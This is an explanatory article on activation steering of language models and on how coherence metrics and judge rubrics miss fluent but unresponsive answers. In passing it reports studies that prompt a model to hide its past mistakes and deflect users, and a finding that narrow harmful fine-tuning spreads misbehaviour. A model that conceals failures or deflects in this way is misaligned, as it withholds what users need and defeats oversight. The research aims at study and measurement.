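# Detecting off-topic or unresponsive outputs from steered language models

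## What is steering, and when has a steered model failed to answer?

Activation steering, or steering, changes what a language model writes by altering its internal activations as it generates text. The model's weights, which were set in training, stay the same. Researchers steer a model to bring out a topic, style or trait, called the target concept, and to learn what the model represents internally. If they steer too hard, the text becomes obviously incoherent. A steered model can also write fluent, well-organized paragraphs that do not answer the prompt, which is harder to notice. A check on how well the text reads may miss this failure.

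### How a vector changes the text

A language model processes text as tokens, pieces about the size of a short word. It turns each token into an activation vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vectors, and researchers call these running totals the residual stream. In GPT-2-XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, each vector holds 1,600 numbers. The model uses the last token's vector from the top layer to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

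Steering acts partway up the stack. At a chosen layer, the researcher replaces the activation h with

h′ = h + αv

Here v is the steering vector, a direction associated with the target concept, and the steering strength α sets how much of v to add. The later layers take h′ as input and run as usual, so the change affects the next-token probabilities.

The common recipe for v is a difference in means. Researchers run the model on texts that express the concept and on texts that do not, record the activations at the chosen layer, and subtract one average from the other:

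v = (mean activation with the concept) − (mean activation without it)

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compare this method with others in *AxBench*, a benchmark of 500 concepts. They rescale v to length one, so α alone sets how far steering moves an activation. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and texts about fishing averaged (3, 1) while other texts averaged (1, 1). The difference is (2, 0), which rescales to (1, 0). With α = 4, steering changes an activation of (0.5, 4) to (4.5, 4), raising only the number that was higher on average for fishing texts.

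With only one text on each side, the vector is one text's activations minus the other's. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) made their vectors this way in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, for instance from the activations for "Love" minus those for "Hate". A vector can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train to express activations as combinations of a few directions from a very large set. Each direction belongs to a feature, and many features match a concept that a person can name.

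Papers differ in where they add the vector. Turner and colleagues add it at only some positions in the text, while Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, add it at every token during generation. Papers also scale the strength α differently, so the same value may steer much more strongly in one paper than in another. Xenos and colleagues multiply α by the length of the activation at each token, because activations differ in size between layers and between model families. With α = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the activation. Wu and colleagues instead multiply a steering factor by the largest activations they recorded for the concept.

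To measure the effect of steering, researchers compare the steered output with an unsteered baseline, which is the same model's response to the same prompt without steering. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 38 "explain how" prompts, on subjects from mathematics to housekeeping. The models' average unsteered scores ranged from 87.8 to 91.8 out of 100, so when one of them fails such a prompt under steering, the prompt is probably not the cause.

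Those scores came from Claude 4.5 Haiku acting as an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's responses against a written rubric. A score's meaning depends on the rubric, and rubrics vary a good deal. Wu and colleagues, for example, collect separate scores for the concept, fit with the instruction, and fluency.

### The wedding vector

Turner and colleagues published an early case of a steered topic displacing everything else. They subtracted the activations for "I do not talk about weddings constantly" from those for "I talk about weddings constantly", then added the resulting vector while GPT-2-XL continued the prompt "I went up to my friend and said". Without the vector, the model wrote a stilted exchange in which one person cannot help another. With it, the speaker said he was going to talk about the wedding in an episode of something called *Wedding Season*. In their diagram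 of the method, they describe the output as heavily biased towards weddings "regardless of the topic of the user prompt". When they used a simpler vector, the word "weddings" minus a blank, over 90% of completions took up the topic at the best layer, compared with about 2% without steering.

A LessWrong post, *Experiments in Evaluating Steering Vectors*, took the idea further. Its writer had GPT-3 estimate only whether a completion mentions or talks about weddings, then combined the three best vectors into one that beat each of them. One result began with a sentence on science as the antidote to superstition and continued, "I'm not a wedding expert, but I know that most people have no idea". The text is fluent and clearly about weddings, but a commenter objected that the wedding talk had little to do with the prompt. The writer replied that single-mindedness had been the aim.

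These cases show that a steered topic can take over a text without wrecking its grammar. They are not quite failures to answer, because a model can fail to answer only if it has been given a request, and GPT-2-XL simply continues whatever text it receives. A man telling his friend about a wedding programme is a perfectly good continuation of "I went up to my friend and said".

### Five outcomes

Suppose a user asks "How do I boil an egg?" while steering pushes the model towards talking about fishing. The table gives a made-up response for each outcome.

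| Outcome | Constructed response | Fluent? | On topic? | Does what the user asked? | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken text | "Egg the line line boil of rod the the water line line." | No | Barely | No | No answer to check |
| Fluent but off-topic | "Trout feed best in the early morning. Cast upstream and let the fly drift back towards you." | Yes | No | No | No answer to check |
| On topic but unresponsive | "Anglers have long packed boiled eggs for a day on the river, since they keep well and need no plate." | Yes | Yes | No | No answer to check |
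| Responsive but wrong | "Lower the egg into boiling water. After one minute the yolk will be hard." | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Responsive, with the target concept | "Lower the egg into boiling water, leave it for ten minutes, about the time it takes to rig a rod, then cool it." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A correct answer with no fishing in it is also possible. In that case the steering has failed and the model has not.

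Fluency is how grammatical and natural a text is, regardless of the prompt. Coherence, in the narrow sense, is how well the parts of a text fit together. Each sentence in "Boil the egg for ten minutes. The river is therefore closed." is fluent, but the two together are incoherent. Some scoring rubrics use "coherence" more broadly to include fit with the prompt. The trout response would score poorly on those rubrics, even though it is coherent in the narrow sense.

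Broken text is the easiest outcome to recognise. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a study of how models represent and mention being tested, lists the steering strength at which each model's outputs first become empty or degenerate. For one model, Qwen3-32B, many combinations of layer and strength produced no output. Broken text can still contain the target concept. When Turner and colleagues raised the coefficient on their longer wedding vector to 100, GPT-2-XL produced "I don't know what i n the being of it" and then went straight back to talking about a wedding, so counting wedding words would not have flagged the output.

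Off-topic text fails on topical relevance, meaning that it isn't about what the prompt asked. McKenzie and colleagues give the clearest published cases, because they deliberately steered models towards concepts unrelated to the prompt. They report that smaller models asked about organising closets while steered towards a "culinary terms" feature write about the culinary concept throughout. When they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability while steering it towards body positions, the model began writing about standing, sitting and lying. The judge scored that attempt 0 out of 100.

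Most of the difficulty lies in the third row of the table, responsiveness, which is whether the response does what the prompt asked. A response can be entirely about eggs without explaining how to boil one. Digressions such as the remark about anglers belong in this row, as do generic replies ("There are many ways to enjoy an egg, and the best one depends on your taste") and needless refusals ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with cooking"). Whether a refusal is needless depends partly on the baseline, because if the unsteered model refuses the same request, the steering did not cause the refusal. Clarifying questions are harder to classify. "Soft or hard?" is a sensible reply to the egg question, but it doesn't explain how to boil the egg. McKenzie and colleagues instruct their judge to treat a response that only asks a clarifying question as containing no attempt, so it gets no score, which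 seems fairer than a zero.

Correctness comes last because only an answer can be right or wrong. Turner and colleagues built a vector from "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" minus "The Eiffel Tower is in France" and had GPT-2-XL continue "To see the eiffel tower, people flock to". The steered model named the Vatican. The prompt is about as close to a question as a text-continuing model gets, and the continuation does name a place, but the wrong one. Without steering, the model put the tower in Paris but added that it had been a gift from the United States and was also known as the Arc de Triomphe. An evaluator who saw only the steered text might blame the vector for errors that GPT-2-XL makes without it.

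One response can also have more than one outcome. In the probability case, Llama-3.3-70B broke off, said it had made a mistake and started again, this time on probability. The second attempt scored 75 because it lost points for a stray reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends. Only 3.8% of that model's steered responses restarted and improved, and the rate was under 1% for each of the four smaller models, but a single label would misdescribe these responses. McKenzie and colleagues found that first attempts were mostly either on topic or completely derailed. This suggests that, with unrelated concepts and at the strengths they used, an answer is seldom hard to tell from a derailment.

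### When the concept belongs in the answer

It is harder to judge whether a steered model has failed to answer when the researcher wants the concept to appear. The steering was meant to produce the fishing rod in the last row of the table, so its presence alone is not a sign of drift. The test is whether the model still carries out the request.

In May 2024 Anthropic briefly offered the public a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with an amplified feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model mentioned the bridge in reply to most queries, "even if it's not directly relevant". When asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it told one about a car that longs to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Both replies bring in the bridge and still do what the user asked, since paying a toll is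 a way to spend $10 and the story is a love story. In *Golden Gate Claude*, the blogger Willison asked for names for a pet pelican, and the model first suggested "Golden Gate", citing the bird's orange colour and "beautiful suspension cables". The suggestion meets the request, though the reasoning belongs in the row for wrong answers. These are selected examples from a demonstration, with no count of the requests that the model failed, so they don't show how often the model wrote about the bridge instead of answering.

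One way to test whether a steered model has answered is to remove everything that belongs to the concept and see whether an answer remains. This works for narrow requests but can fail for open-ended ones. In the egg example, the last response in the table still gives the method without the rod, while the remark about anglers is reduced to the fact that boiled eggs keep well. In the $10 example, removing the bridge leaves nothing, even though the user got a usable suggestion. Almost any purchase satisfies "how to spend $10", and almost any plot satisfies "write a love story", so the concept can supply the whole content of the reply. Boiling an egg has a method, and a reply that leaves it out has not answered, even if it mentions the river gracefully. A set of open-ended writing prompts will therefore produce fewer unresponsive answers than a set of narrow questions, even if the steering is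 identical.

The purpose of the steering can also reverse what counts as success. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) tests four families of targets: ordinary things such as cats, coffee or music; styles such as flattery or heavy use of emoji; refusal; and readable text that is false or makes no sense. When the target is refusal, "I can't help with cooking" is a hit, but it still doesn't answer the egg question. An evaluator therefore has to record separately how the model responded to the request and whether the target appeared.

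McKenzie and colleagues had the opposite purpose. They wanted to see models resist irrelevant steering, so they excluded any feature that was among the 100 most active in the model's ordinary answers to a prompt, and they told the judge to reward a response both for addressing the prompt and for avoiding the steered topic. That rubric suits their question, but it would mark down the egg response with the fishing rod in it, even though someone steering towards fishing would have wanted the fishing rod there. A low score on their scale therefore does not always mean that the question went unanswered.

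## What do coherence scores measure?

An answer can get a lower coherence score because it contains the target concept, and a response can get a high score without answering the prompt. The second error depends largely on whether the evaluator considers the prompt. An evaluator who scores the response alone cannot detect a mismatch with the prompt. Including the prompt makes detection possible, but with some measures it barely changes the score.

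In linguistics, coherence has a narrow sense: the links between sentences, as when a pronoun refers to a noun in the sentence before, or "because" connects a result to its cause. In "Trout feed best in the early morning. They dislike bright light", the pronoun and the shared subject link the two sentences. Papers on steering use the word more loosely, for measures that have little in common.

### Scores computed from the response alone

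Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, steer models by rotating their activations instead of adding a vector to them, and they report four automatic measures of coherence. The best known is perplexity, which shows how predictable a text is to a language model. For a text x of T tokens,

PPL(x) = exp[ −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) ]

The sum runs over all T tokens, and p is the probability the model assigns to each token given the ones before it. The negative logarithm turns a small probability into a large number, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Suppose a text has three tokens, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2. Their negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.69 nats, which average 0.92, so the perplexity is e^0.92, or about 2.5. Dang and Ngo treat a perplexity above 2.0 as a sign that generation may have collapsed.

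The perplexity formula scores each token given the ones before it, but doesn't specify whether those include the prompt. An evaluator can put the prompt before the response and sum the token losses over the response only, or can drop the prompt and score the response alone. Both results are called perplexity. Without the prompt, a paragraph about trout in ordinary English will have low perplexity whatever the user asked.

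The score also depends on which model supplies the probabilities. Dang and Ngo describe perplexity as the model's uncertainty in generating the text. If the steered model does the scoring, a fluent digression may barely raise perplexity, because the steering has already made it likely. With a fishing vector applied, "Trout" might be the most probable first word of a reply to a question about eggs. An unsteered copy of the model would probably assign that word a much lower probability, which is a good reason to use the unsteered copy for scoring.

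Low perplexity is not always a good sign, either. Once a phrase has come round several times, the next repetition is easy to predict, so a model stuck in a loop can produce text with very low perplexity. Counting repeated phrases covers that gap. Dang and Ngo count 4-grams, which are runs of four consecutive tokens. If a response contains N of them and U are different, then

Rep-4 = (N − U) / N

The score is 0 when no run repeats and approaches 1 when the text is all repetition.

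*Beyond Linear Steering* (Oozeer, Marks and colleagues, 2025) includes outputs that show what this measure can and cannot catch. The researchers steered a model in successive steps away from one debating style and towards another, the appeal to precedent. One question was whether the US healthcare system is fundamentally flawed or simply needs reform. By the tenth step the model was repeating "The answer to the United Kingdom". Six repetitions of that phrase contain 33 runs of four words, only six of them different, so the score is 27/33, or about 0.82. (Counting words instead of tokens simplifies the sum and doesn't affect the point.) At the seventh step the model had briefly defended the healthcare system, then turned to the Roman Empire, which under Augustus "did indeed require reform". No run of four words repeats in that passage, so its score is 0. The steering was partly meant to produce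 historical parallels, but the question wasn't about whether Rome needed reform.

Compression is a more general test for repetition, because it can detect patterns of lengths other than four tokens. Dang and Ngo compress the response with gzip, a standard file-compression program, and divide the compressed size by the original size. Repetitive text shrinks a lot, so a low ratio suggests a loop. A high ratio is harder to interpret. Random letters compress badly because they contain few patterns, so gibberish can score better than good prose. Very short texts also get high ratios, because gzip adds a fixed amount of data to every file.

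The fourth measure, language consistency, is the share of characters that belong to the Latin alphabet or are common to many scripts, such as digits and punctuation. It detects when a steered model switches to Chinese or Arabic partway through an English answer. It measures script rather than language, so a reply in French would score almost perfectly.

Repetition, compression and language consistency are all measured without reference to the prompt. The off-topic reply about trout in the egg example has no repeated 4-grams and no foreign characters, and it should compress about as well as any two English sentences of that length. Dang and Ngo wanted to detect collapse, and leaving out the prompt does little harm for that purpose, but a good score doesn't show that the model answered the prompt.

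### Similarity between embeddings

A sentence-embedding model converts a sentence into a vector so that sentences with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Evaluators compare two such vectors a and b by their cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

which is 1 when they point the same way and is usually close to 0 for unrelated sentences. What the number says about a steered response depends entirely on which two texts the evaluator compares.

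Comparing each sentence with the next comes closest to the linguists' sense of coherence. This method uses only the response, so the trout reply passes. It can also miss a gradual change of subject. A response could move from boiled eggs to picnics to riverbanks to trout, with each sentence closely related to the one before it but the last unrelated to the question. A response that repeats one sentence gets the highest possible score, because a sentence is perfectly similar to itself.

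Two recent papers use the same similarity to detect repeated sentences, so they penalise high values that another measure of coherence would reward. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) use a malicious system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the user's message) to make a model hide its mistakes or brush off people in distress, then try to steer it back to honesty or compassion. In conversations of several turns, they count a sentence as reused if its similarity to any sentence from an earlier turn exceeds 0.8. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) adopt that threshold for ten-turn conversations in which they steer an assistant towards one of two competing values, such as independence and security.

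Any measure that gives higher scores for sameness can also mistakenly favor collapsed text. Liscio and colleagues tracked how much a model's expression of a value changed from turn to turn. For one small model, the steadiest conversations were those in which the text had collapsed. The average change in those conversations was 0.13 to 0.20, compared with 0.39 to 0.77 for other steering methods under the same conditions. They attributed the steadiness to looping rather than to a stable value.

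Comparing the response with the prompt takes the question into account. The trout reply should then score low, because it shares almost nothing with a question about eggs. But "Anglers have long packed boiled eggs for a day on the river" might score quite well because it mentions the right food, even though it doesn't answer the question. A correct answer such as "Ten minutes" might score low because it shares no words with the question. Some papers call this comparison coherence, though it measures topical relevance.

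Herbster and colleagues also compare the steered response with the response that the same model gives under a benign system prompt without steering. This comparison reflects the question only indirectly, through the two responses to it. If the question is about eggs and the target concept is fishing, a response that drifts into discussing trout should differ from an ordinary answer about eggs, but so should a good answer that mentions a fishing rod. The comparison also works better for narrow questions than for open ones, because two good love stories may have only their topic in common.

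### Cross-entropy with the question in the context

Herbster and colleagues also have a measure that combines the response and the question more directly. They take the text y that the steered model wrote and compute

H = −(1/T) Σ log P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, s⁺, q)

Here q is the user's question and s⁺ is the benign system prompt, an instruction to be honest or compassionate. The probabilities P come from the same model without steering. The evaluator gives this unsteered model the system prompt, the question and the steered text, and records the probability it assigns to each token of that text. H is the average negative log-probability per token, known as cross-entropy, and the perplexity is e^H. For comparison, Herbster and colleagues compute the same quantity for the unsteered model's own response.

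This settles the two choices that the perplexity formula left open, by including the question in the context and turning the steering off. But H still combines several things. It rises with bad grammar and with a poor fit to the question. A fluent, relevant lie can also raise it, because a model instructed to be honest would be unlikely to write one. That suits an experiment on restoring honesty. But if someone steered a model towards fishing and scored the output under an ordinary system prompt, each mention of a fishing rod would raise H, even where the steering was meant to produce it.

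Averaging causes a more serious problem for detecting off-topic text. Suppose the steered model starts to explain how to boil an egg, then switches to trout with the sentence "Trout feed best in the early morning". After a question about eggs, the unsteered model gives "Trout" a very low probability, say 8 nats below that of an ordinary token, which makes it about 3,000 times less likely. The rest of the sentence is unsurprising once "Trout" is in the context. Most of the penalty for changing the subject therefore falls on the words where the subject changes, and averaging over the whole output dilutes it.

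In a 200-token answer, those 8 nats add 8/200 = 0.04 to the average, which multiplies perplexity by e^0.04, an increase of about 4%. In general, a change of subject that adds c nats to a text of T tokens multiplies perplexity by e^(c/T). A perplexity of 1.6 would become about 1.67, still well below the 2.0 at which Dang and Ngo suspect collapse. Doubling the perplexity would take about 139 extra nats, or about 17 changes of subject at 8 nats each.

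The calculation slightly underestimates how much the digression raises perplexity. The question stays in the context, so the unsteered model may keep giving some probability to a return to eggs. If this added 0.1 nats for each of the 150 tokens after the switch, that would add 15 nats to the original 8, and perplexity would rise by about 12% instead of 4%. The size of this effect will vary with the model and the topic, but it would have to be several times larger before a complete change of subject stood out from ordinary differences between answers.

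The 8 nats also raise the average less in a long response, and steering can make responses longer. When Herbster and colleagues steered towards compassion by adding a fixed vector, the average length grew from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 at high strengths. In a 1,000-token response, the same switch raises perplexity by less than 1%. To compare responses of different lengths fairly, Herbster and colleagues compute H on the first 50 tokens only. A switch within those tokens adds 0.16 to the average and raises perplexity by about 17%, which is easier to notice. A later switch adds nothing, because the measure ignores everything after token 50, which is 95% of a 1,000-token response.

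Herbster and colleagues found that H was lowest near their chosen steering strengths, except when they added a fixed vector for honesty, in which case H rose at higher strengths. They take this as support for their LLM judge's scores. The result is reasonable evidence that the steered responses began as a well-behaved model's might, but it is very little evidence about how they continued. The comparison of embeddings between whole responses provides some evidence about that.

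An evaluator can avoid the dilution by looking for spikes in the surprisal of individual tokens instead of averaging it. "Trout" would then stand out among neighbours with a surprisal of a nat or less. An unusual surname or a precise figure would also stand out, so the evaluator still has to check whether each spike is a fault.

### What evaluators ask an LLM judge

An LLM judge can read a whole response and identify it as off-topic, but the score will reflect this only if the judge is given the prompt and the rubric penalizes off-topic responses. Published rubrics differ on both conditions, even when their scores share a name.

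In AxBench, Wu and colleagues score fluency from 0 to 2 without showing the judge the instruction, and they separately score how well the reply relates to the instruction. The trout reply could, and should, get full marks for fluency. Betley and colleagues, who found that training a model on a narrow harmful task can make it misbehave much more widely, used a rubric that gives the judge both the question and the answer. Its top score requires that the model "clearly understood the question". The rubric also appears in *Persona Vectors* (2025), a study of steering towards traits such as flattery.

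That requirement should count against the trout reply, which shows no understanding of a question about eggs. It is less useful for catching answers that are on topic but unresponsive. For example, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with cooking" shows that the model understood the question, so a judge who took the wording literally could give this needless refusal full marks for coherence.

Herbster and colleagues define their coherence score differently in the main text and the appendix. In the main text, it covers linguistic quality, meaning fluency, structure and grammar. The appendix adds relevance and places off-topic responses in the lowest band, from 1 to 24 out of 100. The trout reply should therefore score well under the first definition but poorly under the second.

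Liscio and colleagues adapted this rubric and printed the full prompt, in which the same tension is sharper. The judge reads the conversation so far and scores the latest reply. The lowest band again includes text that is "completely off-topic", and the hints for low scores include a complete failure to respond to the question. But the prompt also includes instructions to "Judge ONLY the form, NOT the content" and not to penalise a reply for being wrong or unhelpful. Under these instructions, a single grammatical, consistent sentence can score between 85 and 100.

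| Rubric | What the judge reads | Faults that concern the prompt | Where the trout reply belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, fluency | The response alone | None | Can get the top score |
| Betley and colleagues; *Persona Vectors* | The question and the response | Not understanding the question | Below the top score |
| Herbster and colleagues | The response and, since relevance counts, presumably the prompt | Being off-topic | 1–24 |
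| Liscio and colleagues | The conversation so far | Being completely off-topic; not responding at all | 1–24 by the bands, 85–100 by the notes on form |

A judge that follows the bands will score the trout reply at least 60 points lower than a judge that follows the notes. The rubric is less ambiguous about the other kinds of failure. The remark about anglers and their boiled eggs should score well, because it is not completely off-topic and the judge is told to ignore unhelpfulness. A recipe with the wrong cooking time should also score well. At best, then, the rubric can detect only replies that are completely off-topic.

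Herbster and colleagues tell the judge to ignore content so that they can measure whether steering makes a callous model kinder separately from whether it damages the writing. If the judge took marks off for coldness, the coherence score would partly repeat the compassion score. Their unsteered results suggest that the separation mostly worked. When the system prompt told Llama-3.3-70B to report a past failure truthfully, its replies averaged 93 for honesty and 95 for coherence. When the prompt told it to deflect, honesty fell to 24 but coherence fell only to 94.

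Those figures also show a drawback of the separation. Each user in that experiment asked about something the model had done, and many of the deflecting replies must have withheld what the user wanted to know, since the honesty rubric counts omission as well as lying. The coherence scores hardly reflected this, which suggests that a reply can leave a question unanswered and still score near-perfectly. These results don't test how the judge scores off-topic replies, because a deflecting reply still deals with the right subject.

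In practice, the judge used by Liscio and colleagues mostly caught broken text. In the conversations about independence and security, the unsteered Qwen3-14B averaged 83.5 for coherence. When they steered it towards security by adding a vector, and the simulated user also favoured security, the average fell to 25.0. The share of reused sentences in the same conversations rose from 0.09 to 0.74, and they report that the model looped until it ran out of tokens. An automatic count of repetition would have detected the same problem. The judge also had little chance to apply the clause about off-topic replies, because security is on topic for a user who is deciding whether to leave a stable job.

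Some papers don't make clear what their coherence score covers. Oozeer and colleagues have GPT-4o-Mini rate steered text from 0 to 100 and use the result to decide how hard to steer. They describe the rating as the coherence of a generation, but elsewhere they treat it as a test of whether the steered model is behaving out of distribution, meaning differently from how it normally does. Neither description specifies how to score an orderly paragraph about trout written in response to a question about eggs, which is coherent in the narrow sense but very unlike a normal answer.

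### Comparing scores between papers

Equal coherence scores from different papers can therefore mean different things, and none of them shows on its own that the model did what the user asked. A high score from a judge that is given only the response means that the text reads well. A high score on the rubric that Betley and colleagues used should also mean that the model understood the question. A high score on the rubric of Liscio and colleagues may mean that the reply was on topic, depending on which instruction the judge gave more weight.

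Coherence scores also differ in whether they are averaged over a conversation. Liscio and colleagues average over ten turns, so if nine replies score 93 and one scores 10 because it is entirely about trout, the conversation still scores 84.7. A paper that scores single replies would report the same failure as a 10. Averaging over turns dilutes the failure much as averaging over tokens does in cross-entropy.

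A coherence score needs to be compared with the same model's unsteered score, even within one paper that uses the same judge and rubric throughout. In the conversations about independence and security, Qwen3-14B averaged 83.5 without steering. Llama-3.1-70B averaged a similar 84.2 when Liscio and colleagues steered it towards security with a vector whose strength adapted to the model's activations, and the user also pushed towards security. Llama's unsteered average was 93.1, so its average had dropped by nearly nine points.

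## How does steering produce fluent text that ignores the prompt?

The most likely cause of fluent off-topic answers is that steering pushes the model towards the target concept at every token, whatever the question. Early off-topic words may then reinforce this effect, because the model treats them as context for what comes next. A steering vector can also carry an unintended topic from its training examples. Experiments partly support each explanation, but none measures how often each one causes fluent off-topic answers.

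### A push that ignores the question

In the formula h′ = h + αv, only h depends on the prompt. The vector v and the strength α stay the same whether the user asks about eggs or holidays. Later layers can still draw on the prompt's tokens, but αv also influences the output, so whether the answer stays on topic depends on how strongly the prompt favours its own subject.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that after the egg question the unsteered model makes a sentence opening about fishing 8 nats less likely than one about eggs, and that steering adds s nats to the log-odds of fishing. If those are the only two options, the model changes the subject at a given opening with probability

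p = 1 / (1 + e^(8−s))

With s = 4, p is 1.8%, so an answer with ten sentence openings has about a 17% chance of at least one change of subject. With s = 6, p is 12% and the chance is 72%. If the user instead asks "What did you do at the weekend?", fishing might start only 2 nats behind. The model would then open on fishing 88% of the time with s = 4, even though the same strength rarely disturbs the egg answer. In real models, steering doesn't simply add a constant to the log-odds, because the later layers transform activations in more complicated ways, but prompts will still differ in how much steering it takes to push the answer off topic.

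Steering probably changes the subject of a text more easily than its grammar. "Trout" and "Lower" are both grammatical ways to begin a sentence, so a fishing vector can change the subject there and leave the grammar intact. An ungrammatical word usually starts with a much lower probability, and a fishing vector doesn't particularly raise it. There would then be a range of strengths at which the subject has changed but the sentences are still grammatical. McKenzie and colleagues tried ten strengths on Llama-3.3-70B, and their results are consistent with this. The model recovered from off-topic text most often at intermediate strengths, while stronger steering degraded the output into repetition.

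Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, argue that a single strength for every prompt and token will steer some inputs too little and others too much. Their method instead chooses, for each token and each layer it steers, the largest α that satisfies

d(h + αv) ≤ ε

Here d is the distance between the steered activation and the activations the model produces for prompts showing the target behaviour, and 95% of those activations lie within ε. In tests on six models, the method gave a better trade-off between steering performance and perplexity than two rival methods. But perplexity changes little when the subject changes, so this result doesn't show that the answers stayed on topic. The rule doesn't guarantee that either, because if the target were fishing, an activation typical of fishing prompts would satisfy the rule even when the user had asked about eggs.

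Xenos and colleagues tune the strength for each concept and model, and their choices vary widely. For words related to fishing, their own method worked best with an added vector 0.5 times as long as the activation in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.6 times in Qwen3-8B and 0.9 times in Gemma-2-9B. But they pick each strength by its average score over a set of prompts, so it may still be too high for some of those prompts.

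*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) provides direct evidence that one steering vector affects different inputs differently. Across 36 sets of two-choice questions, the effect varied from question to question, even where steering worked on average. The experiment doesn't test whether this variation causes off-topic output, because the model could only choose between two answers.

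### Off-topic words become context

Once a model has written "Trout feed best in the early morning", it is more likely to write another sentence about trout, even without the steering vector. A single change of subject could therefore be enough to take the rest of the answer off topic.

McKenzie and colleagues tested part of this idea with Llama-3.3-70B, using 447 cases in which the model had restarted its answer under steering. When the steered model wrote from the beginning, its relevance score averaged 8.7. When it continued an on-topic opening that the model had written without steering, the judge scored only the continuation, which averaged 30.4. The steering was the same both times, so this is good evidence that recent on-topic words help keep a response on topic, although the average score was still low.

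The explanation for drift also requires that off-topic words keep a response off topic. McKenzie and colleagues came close to testing this when they gave the unsteered model the first 500 to 2,000 characters of a steered, off-topic response to continue. The model explicitly restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of trials, depending on the length of the opening. In the other trials, it may have continued on the wrong subject or returned to the question without comment, and the published figures don't separate these outcomes. It is therefore still unknown how long off-topic words can keep a response off topic without steering.

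### A topic from the training examples

A difference-in-means vector contains every systematic difference between the two sets of texts, including those the researcher didn't intend. If most of the fishing texts are holiday stories and the other texts are not, the vector also partly represents holidays. A topic that is equally common in both sets cancels out.

Xenos and colleagues planted such a topic on purpose. They grouped AxBench instructions into five topics by clustering their activations, then built two training sets of equal size for ten concepts. One kept the natural mix of topics, while about 90% of the examples in the other came from a single cluster. For each concept they computed the displacement

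δ = (mean activation for the concept) − (average of the means for all concepts)

With the skewed examples, δ had a cosine of 0.849 with the direction of the planted topic. Scaled to length one, δ has a component of 0.849 along that direction and √(1 − 0.849²) = 0.53 perpendicular to it. δ therefore pushed activations 1.6 times as far along the planted topic as in all other directions combined.

The AxBench score, which runs from 0 to 2, fell from 0.565 with the balanced examples to 0.306 with the skewed ones. Xenos and colleagues then removed the planted direction u, replacing δ with δ − u(uᵀδ), and the score rose to 0.583. This is strong evidence that the unwanted topic caused the drop, because they changed nothing else about the vector.

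Their own method removes much of the unwanted topic without any topic labels. It uses a matrix S for each concept, which records how far that concept's activations lie from the common average in each direction, and computes

A = S(target) − r × (average S of the other concepts)

The weight r sets how heavily to penalise directions that the other concepts share. The method keeps the part of δ along the directions where A is largest. Holiday stories would appear in the examples for many concepts, so A would be small in the "holiday" direction. With the skewed examples, the projected vector had a cosine of 0.071 with the planted topic and scored 0.543, 88% of its score with the balanced examples. The method should work less well on a topic that appears only in the target's examples, because the other concepts' examples would contain little of it to subtract.

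The experiment doesn't show that the steered answers were about the planted topic. The AxBench score is the harmonic mean of three ratings from 0 to 2, for the concept (c), fit with the instruction (i) and fluency (f):

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

A reply's overall score is 0 if any of its ratings for concept, instruction or fluency is 0. In one example, Xenos and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B an arithmetic question about quarterly profits while steering it towards accountability. One steering method produced a paragraph on "the complex interplay between individual actions and the broader societal structures", which the judge rated 1 for concept, 0 for instruction and 2 for fluency. A difference-in-means vector produced a reply about the percentages that never mentioned accountability, which the judge rated 0, 2 and 2. Both replies score 0, so the overall score doesn't distinguish a reply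 that fails to address the question from one that fails to express the concept.

A planted topic could lower the score by drawing the response away from the instruction, or by taking up so much of the steering's effect that the concept never appears. To tell which happened, an evaluator would need the three ratings individually, and ideally a fourth for the planted topic. Methods that don't add a fixed vector can also produce off-topic answers. Linear-AcT, which produced the paragraph on societal structures, instead applies a fitted transformation to the activations.

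Ordinary training sets may contain similar confusions by accident. Braun compared seven ways of writing the training prompts and found that they produced vectors with distinct directions for the same behaviour. If a behaviour corresponds to one direction, most of those vectors must contain something else. The vectors performed about equally well on two-choice questions, but such questions would be unlikely to reveal a stray topic.

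Braun also found that steering is more reliable when the differences between paired training examples point in similar directions. A researcher can measure that agreement to find out whether the examples are inconsistent, but it probably wouldn't reveal a planted topic. If nearly every fishing example were a holiday story, the differences would agree partly because they all contained "holiday".

### Relevance across fifty behaviours

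Bas and Novak (2025) measured the loss of relevance over a much wider range of targets in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (retitled *What Can We Actually Steer?* in the January 2026 version). They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, personas such as pirates, misconduct such as deception, style, and public figures. They added each vector at layer 15, with strengths from 1 to 20. For comparison, they prompted Llama and a GPT-4-series model to adopt each behaviour.

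GPT-4.1 scored the responses from 0 to 100 for relevance and coherence. The relevance rubric covers how well a response fits the question and penalises digressions and made-up content. The coherence rubric covers consistency and fluency in context. Mean relevance was 44.0 under steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. Mean coherence was 49.3 under steering and about 88 with prompting. Both scores fell as steering strength increased, approaching zero at the highest levels. Instruction scores on AxBench also fall as steering gets stronger.

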